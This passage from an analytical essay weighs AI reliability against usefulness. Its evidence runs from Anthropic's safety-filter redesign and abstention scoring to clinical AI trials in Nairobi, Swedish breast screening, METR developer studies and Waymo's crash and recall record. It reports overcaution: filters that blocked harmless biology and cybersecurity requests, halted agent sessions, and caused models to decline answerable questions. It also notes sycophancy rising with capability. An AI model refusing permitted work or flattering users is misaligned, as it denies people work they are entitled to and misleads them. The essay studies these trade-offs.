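Reading the question and answer together made the filter more effective but 50% more expensive to run. The next design saved money by checking everything with a cheap filter and sending only suspicious cases to a stronger one. Because a flag from the cheap filter leads to a second check rather than a refusal, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The final design replaces the cheap filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter, and the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

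Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of single queries. Compared with the rebuilt copy of the original system, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the last step of the redesign raised them slightly. The cost savings are much clearer. The security gain from the last step is uncertain, because testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and the previous design's rate would have predicted between one and two.

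Even so, the filter came to need much less computing, refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and showed no sign of getting weaker, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. It now refuses one query in 2,000. Filtering those 2,000 queries takes as much extra computing as running the model on 20 of them, so wrongful refusals may now be the smaller burden for a typical user. An agent is more exposed to refusals than a person asking one question. If refusals were independent, about 5% of tasks with 100 queries would have at least one.

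An average over all users also does not show which users get most of the refusals. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that the broad filter let everyone else use the model in the meantime. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

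Independent testers measured the safeguards' effect on the product as sold. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, which moved it from second place to 94th. A drop this large suggests that blocked questions counted as wrong. The effect was small on a test of longer agent tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it, for an overall rate of 22.0%.

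In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the filter. Diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show what share of harmless questions the filters still stop. In August the model still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional drug development.

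Filters can also get worse for users when the developer responds to a new threat. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, it said the filter would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Better engineering reduces false alarms at a given level of protection, but the developer still chooses that level.

### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid failures by abstaining when it is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains.

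In an article accompanying the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

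Whether those two points matter depends on how much harm an error does. GPT-5-thinking-mini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true in nearly any real use. But neither model is fit to answer questions this hard without a check. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini would do more harm than good overall if a wrong answer did more than 85% as much harm as a right answer did good.

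The comparison doesn't isolate abstention, because the models differ in other respects. If o4-mini had declined another 51% of the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points. GPT-5-thinking-mini scored only two points lower than o4-mini, so it must either be able to answer more of the questions or be fairly good at declining the ones it would get wrong. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that tests of short factual answers can mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from the list of accepted ones.

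Kalai and colleagues propose stating the price of an error in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose

t / (1 − t)

points, while a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right. This is the same rule as the break-even condition for using a system unchecked, with the value of a success set to 1.

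Instructing models to abstain can also make them decline questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions with an instruction to decline when evidence was missing. The instruction stopped both models from making up answers, but each also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. A separate 100-question test in the same study couldn't detect needless abstention, because none of its questions had supporting evidence and abstaining was always the right response.

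### Accuracy and resistance to tampering

The oldest trade-off in this literature concerns image classifiers. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry. In adversarial training, the training program looks for the most damaging small change to each picture and teaches the classifier to get the altered picture right. In symbols, it chooses the weights θ that minimise

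average over pictures of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every pixel change in δ no larger than ε

where x is the picture, y its correct label and L the size of the error. The resulting classifier is more robust, meaning that it holds up better against such changes, but it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the main explanations for the conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the conflict arises for some kinds of data. In their example, one feature of a picture gives the right label 95% of the time and is hard to tamper with. Hundreds of weaker features together give the right label almost always, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. A classifier that has to withstand the attacker must ignore the weaker features, which limits its accuracy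 to 95%. Ilyas and colleagues argued that real pictures also contain useful features that an attacker can easily reverse.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one simplified class of models, adversarial training reduces ordinary performance by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Stutz and colleagues, who dispute that robustness and ordinary performance conflict in general. They distinguish altered pictures that still resemble natural ones from those that don't.

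On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network of modest size labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and almost none after a strong attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a method that labels 82.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 51.0% after an attack. When the researchers trained a rival method against larger changes to the pictures, its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its accuracy under attack rose by only 0.2 points.

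The trade-off has narrowed for developers with enough computing power. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 74% under attack, using a much larger network and many more artificial training images. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the 82.6% network is better than the ordinary one only when attackers have tampered with more than a fifth of the pictures. For the 94% network, that threshold is about 4%, assuming that an ordinary network of the same size would label 97% of unaltered pictures correctly. Few systems face attacks on even that scale, so robustness is still useful mainly where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

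### When safety scores measure capability

People who claim that safety and usefulness improve together often point to a new model that beats its predecessor on tests of both. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) shows why this is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues combined models' results on general benchmarks into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely, including many tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

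Such a model may well be safer, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the benefit then comes from capability, which supports the view that reliability will mostly improve without dedicated work, and isn't evidence that safety work made the model more useful. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 and the drop in errors from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini could also come from capability. OpenAI's controlled pair and the experiments on safety training largely avoid this problem because they start from the same model or hold its design fixed.

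Other safety measures don't follow capability in this way. Ren and colleagues found that bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model correlated only weakly with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for making weapons. If a more capable new model only matches its predecessor on those tests, a good deal of successful safety work may have kept its scores from getting worse.

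## Randomised trials in clinics and software teams

Randomised trials can show whether using AI helps patients recover or programmers finish their work sooner, which benchmark scores can't. Researchers randomly assign who works with the AI, so the groups should otherwise be much alike.

The main trials each used AI differently. In Kenyan clinics, it checked clinicians' work for mistakes, as a safeguard against human error. In Swedish breast screening, it determined how much human checking each scan received. In software projects, it did some of the work and developers checked it.

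### An error-checker in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and an internship but is not a physician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's record for errors while the clinician is still writing it.

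In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The new version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to the model, which returns a colour. Green produces a tick, and yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a likely serious error and produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge but can then leave the decision unchanged.

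Penda worked hard to decide what should trigger a red alert. At first the model raised one whenever a patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have taken more time than the clinics had, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It also fixed a fault that caused a new alert when clinicians acknowledged an earlier one. Engineers made most of these changes by rewriting the model's instructions and examples, without retraining it.

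The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
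|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, the physicians found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and a diagnostic error in about 29% and 35%. One fewer treatment error for every 14 visits is a large effect for a tool that only gives advice.

In the first month, clinicians were not acting on the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the figure was nearly the same whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda found that heavy use had slowed the software, so advice sometimes arrived too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers and respected colleagues also began to coach clinicians, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone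 else's. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool needed this active rollout to work well. That is plausible, but the coaching and the faster software came at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The difference between the two periods could also be partly luck. The 95% confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors overlap, running from −3% to 11% in the first month and from 7% to 18% afterwards, and the effect on the choice of tests didn't grow.

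Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average visit also lengthened by 3.4 minutes, Penda's 1,000 daily visits would need an extra 57 hours of clinicians' time a day. But clinicians with the tool seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group.

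Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), which adds noise but shouldn't favour either group. A more serious weakness of the ratings is that the physicians saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When language models rated the same kind of record, the reduction in treatment errors was about 20%, larger than in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate favourably. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

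About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered, and their answers may be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients were less likely to seek further care elsewhere if their clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine (8%) than if all of their medicine was appropriate (12%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

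Two deaths show how such a tool could help and how it can fail. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The model, whose output was hidden from the clinician, had raised several red alerts about the case. An infant with low oxygen levels died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. It had recommended oxygen, but the case came in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

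### Better records and similar outcomes

A second trial at Penda tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They used this cluster-randomised design, which randomises clinicians rather than individual patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient will still know it when treating the next.

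Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, defined as returning with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or specialist care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). However, patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the other. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result changed direction after this adjustment, so it doesn't support a firm conclusion either way.

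The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one. It was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, in line with the fall in treatment errors in the first study, that would prevent about 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

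The tool improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating from the panel for their diagnoses, notes and treatment plans. This large apparent improvement had little visible effect on patients.

Catching more errors could add only a little, partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, but only 2% of patients in the second trial's control group had a treatment failure. If the two groups of physicians had similar standards, at most about one error in 28 led to a treatment failure within two weeks, so the average uncaught error did little harm.

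A longer trial might have found more benefit, because some errors, such as missing high blood pressure, take more than two weeks to do harm. But clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose new cases of high blood pressure or to use antibiotics correctly. This suggests that some of the improvement was only in the notes, though the antibiotic figures come from only a few hundred patients.

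Clinicians also made limited use of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92%, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Unlike the main period of the first study, this trial had no special incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from the tool.

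The tool may still be useful even though outcomes didn't change, because the model cost only about 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software, and Agweyu and colleagues don't claim that the tool saves money overall. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay seen in the first study had largely disappeared. There was no sign that the tool harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

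### How many radiologists read each scan

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan, because either may miss a cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. Their instructions were to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

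As a safeguard, the researchers checked after the first 80,000 women whether the AI group's detection rate was above a minimum of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was 6.1, so the trial continued.

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
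| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists working with the AI found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They tend to be more dangerous, and a rise would have suggested that single readers were missing cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial shows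 that halving the number of readers for most scans probably didn't cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduces them.

The extra cancers found at screening far outnumber the roughly 11 interval cancers avoided. Some of the others would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have troubled the patient) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

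The 44% saving depends almost entirely on where the researchers set the threshold. The makers of the software had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score. If a share d of scans goes to two readers and the rest go to one, the saving compared with double reading is

(1 − d) / 2

and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

| Scores that two radiologists read | Readings per 100 scans | Saving |
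|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0% |
| 8 to 10 | 130 | 35% |
| 9 and 10 | 120 | 40% |
| 10 only (MASAI) | 110 | 45% |
| None | 100 | 50% |

Workload actually fell by slightly less than 45%, partly because difficult cases went to a meeting of two radiologists. A review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, describes an earlier study in which only cases scored 1 to 7 went to a single reader. That reduced workload by 32.6%, also close to the formula's prediction.

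Choosing a tenth of the scans at random for double reading would have saved as much reading as the AI did, so the saving is not evidence that the AI's scores are reliable. The evidence comes from how the cancers were scored. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had received a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, 0.6 to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women were in scans that only one radiologist read. Giving the scans that scored 9 a second reading would have required 100 more readings per 1,000 women and could have helped with only some of those cancers. A less reliable score would have left more cancers below the threshold, and the hospital would have needed more double reading to find them.

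MASAI tested the triage, the visible scores and the marks as one package. The triage must explain the reduction in readings, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers detected, since fewer readings should, if anything, detect fewer cancers. The scores, the marks and the instruction to call back the riskiest women probably explain the extra detections. The scores might also do harm if radiologists rely on them too much and read a scan that scored 2 less carefully. A German programme comes closer to testing a single safeguard, a "safety net" that warns radiologists who have cleared a suspicious scan.

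The way a clinic uses the AI may matter as much as the AI itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compares MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. That arrangement found about 4% more cancers, compared with 29% more in MASAI. The meta-analysis also reports an average across three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The software and populations also differed, so the gap between 4% and 29% can't be attributed to the arrangement alone.

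### Experienced developers and early-2025 AI

In the software trials, people had to find the AI's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run for METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for it. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

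Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was the AI's low reliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. The other four were that developers overestimated how much AI would help, already knew the code very well, were working on large and complex projects, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

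As a rough calculation, if a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it, and developers spent about 11 of those minutes (9%) checking and repairing the AI's output. Without that work, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. More reliable output would also have saved the time they spent requesting suggestions that they then threw away. Unreliability could therefore account for more than half of the slowdown, but this is an inference from how developers spent their time, because the trial did not compare the AI with a more reliable one.

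*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with the opposite result. In that trial, 96 Google engineers did the same assigned task, and AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers can't rely on years of familiarity with an assigned task, so the two results are compatible if AI helps developers more when they know less about the problem.

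Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, and did not find the 2025 slowdown again. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR believes these figures understate the benefit, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

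A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4%, and one such 20-hour task. Together they would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of 49%. If the developer withheld the long task, the measured saving would be only 4%.

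The data give some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the tasks they withheld were also ones they expected AI to shorten substantially, the true average saving is higher than the measured one. It's hard to know how much higher, because the developers in the first trial were so wrong about their own speed. Some participants in the second trial also worked on another task while an agent was running, so the hours they recorded for each task may be unreliable.

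The volume of code produced is no substitute for such a trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculates that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa presents it as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work and still took longer. AI very likely saves developers time now, since the tools have improved a great deal, but these studies don't show how much of the saving comes from fewer errors and how much from greater speed or ability.

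### Testing the safeguard separately from the tool

None of these trials randomly varied the reliability work while keeping the AI the same. MASAI, the METR trials and the Penda trials all compared people who had AI with people who didn't. In the Penda trials, the AI itself checked clinicians' work for errors, so they are good evidence about that kind of safeguard but only indirect evidence about whether tuning its alerts was worthwhile. The closest thing to a test of the tuning and coaching is the comparison between Penda's first month and the weeks that followed, which wasn't randomised.

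A direct test would be practical in all three settings. Penda could show the original alerts to half of its clinicians and the tuned alerts to the other half, using the same model for both. A hospital could give every radiologist the same risk scores but show the marks to only half. A software company could run automatic tests on an agent's code before showing it to half of its developers, skip the tests for the other half, and measure how long each task takes to finish to the usual standard.

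Such a test at Penda could be fairly small if it measured treatment errors. To find out whether coaching and faster software caused the reduction in errors to grow from 4% to 13%, physicians would need to rate about 5,000 visits, fewer than they rated in the first study. That number allows for the similarity of visits to the same clinician. Measuring the effect on treatment failure would take far more patients than the 130,000 needed to test the tool itself, because the difference between two versions of a tool is usually smaller than the difference between having it and not having it.

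## Operating records of driverless cars

Operating records can cover years of ordinary use, including failures too rare to appear in a randomised trial, which usually follows one version of a tool for a few months. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) have some of the best public records of any AI system, because US regulators require operators to report crashes, and the largest operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Regulators can also ban an operator from particular roads or whole cities, so the records show some of the service lost because of unreliability.

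### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average local drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences it publishes.

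| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

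The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the benchmark group, while a Waymo collision usually involves only one Waymo. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure as the benchmark would make Waymo look about 1.7 times as bad by comparison.

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its own staff made these choices, but the choices are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. If Waymo's record were actually no better than the benchmark, the company would have had to hide more than 800 injury crashes from the regulator. Waymo also publishes the underlying data so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

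The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and other robotaxi companies don't volunteer their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

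The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it is based on three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo may also have missed some cases because it depends on police reports that it can't always get in time. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough to detect a difference.

The size of the reduction also depends on the human crash rate. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates were similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles), so the difference comes mostly from the human rates, which were 6.71 and 2.49. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would presumably compare better with Waymo. The age of people's cars seems to matter little. In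 a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than average drivers on city streets. But this comparison, like the randomised trials, doesn't isolate the effect of reliability engineering. It also provides little information about failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car stopping in the road and staying there.

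### Growth in miles, cities and freeway rides

Waymo's service grew quickly while its crash record stayed good. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the period to September 2025, and the total mileage more than doubled over the next nine months. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier, in 11 cities. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026.

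Robotaxi companies offered rides on city streets before freeways. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that in November 2025 Waymo became the first to offer freeway rides, which were eventually available in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Miami and Austin.

Safety affects growth partly because companies need permits to expand. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025. Waymo then asked a second state regulator, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. A bad crash record would probably have made both approvals harder to get.

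A robotaxi company's growth alongside a good record doesn't prove that the record caused the growth, because funding for more cars and passenger demand also affect how fast it expands. Growth may also improve the record, since more driving exposes more failures for engineers to repair, a process called reliability growth. Looking only at Waymo also leaves out companies that closed after a serious accident, so success and safety will appear together in its history.

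The timing of Waymo's expansions also provides little evidence that safety improvements led to them. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly, but they don't show an improvement before each expansion. Waymo's record may already have been good enough for it to expand as fast as it could build and staff its fleet. The published comparison excludes freeway driving, so it can't have justified the expansion onto freeways.

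### Failures that cost service and failures that didn't

Cases where a specific failure led a regulator or the company to withdraw service are better evidence of cause and effect. The table lists the main cases since autumn 2025. Most led to recalls, which in the United States are formal notices of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can often fix them with a software update.

| Date | Failure mode | Fix | Service lost |
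|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Cars drive on before a school bus has withdrawn its stop sign | Software update | None |
| December 2025 | Cars wait for human confirmation at unlit traffic signals | Software update | San Francisco rides for about a day |
| April 2026 | A car slows for a flooded road but doesn't stop | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive | Rides in those places and times, and later all rides in Atlanta for a time |
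| April and May 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes | Software update and better warning of closures | Public freeway rides for at least ten weeks |
| October and November 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes again | None by 30 November | All freeway rides |
| November 2026 (recall) | Cars don't stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand | Software update | None reported |

A software update in August 2025 caused the school bus failure, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and a car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Police issued 12 citations, but there were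 no collisions. Engineers found the cause in October and had updated every car by 17 November. The cars stayed in service, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*.

The fix was incomplete. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin counted at least five more illegal passes after the update. A year later the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after it. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, while the later incidents span almost a year. If the two periods had equal numbers of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 80%, ignoring school holidays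 and growth in the fleet. To judge whether the fix worked, the regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

Too much caution caused Waymo's driverless service to fail during a power cut in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city and put out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind. Cars waited in junctions and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

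Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that the remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If an outage raises this to 1,000, 400 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask will wait 40 minutes. Abstaining by asking a person causes little delay when cars get confused one at a time, but it can fail badly when something confuses them all at once.

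Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment and would now adapt it to a larger fleet. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit signals with fewer confirmation requests. The confirmation step resembles the old guard in the delegation model, whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits once the system behind it had improved. This is also the clearest example of the trade-off hypothesis in Waymo's record, though the company lost only about a day of service in one city.

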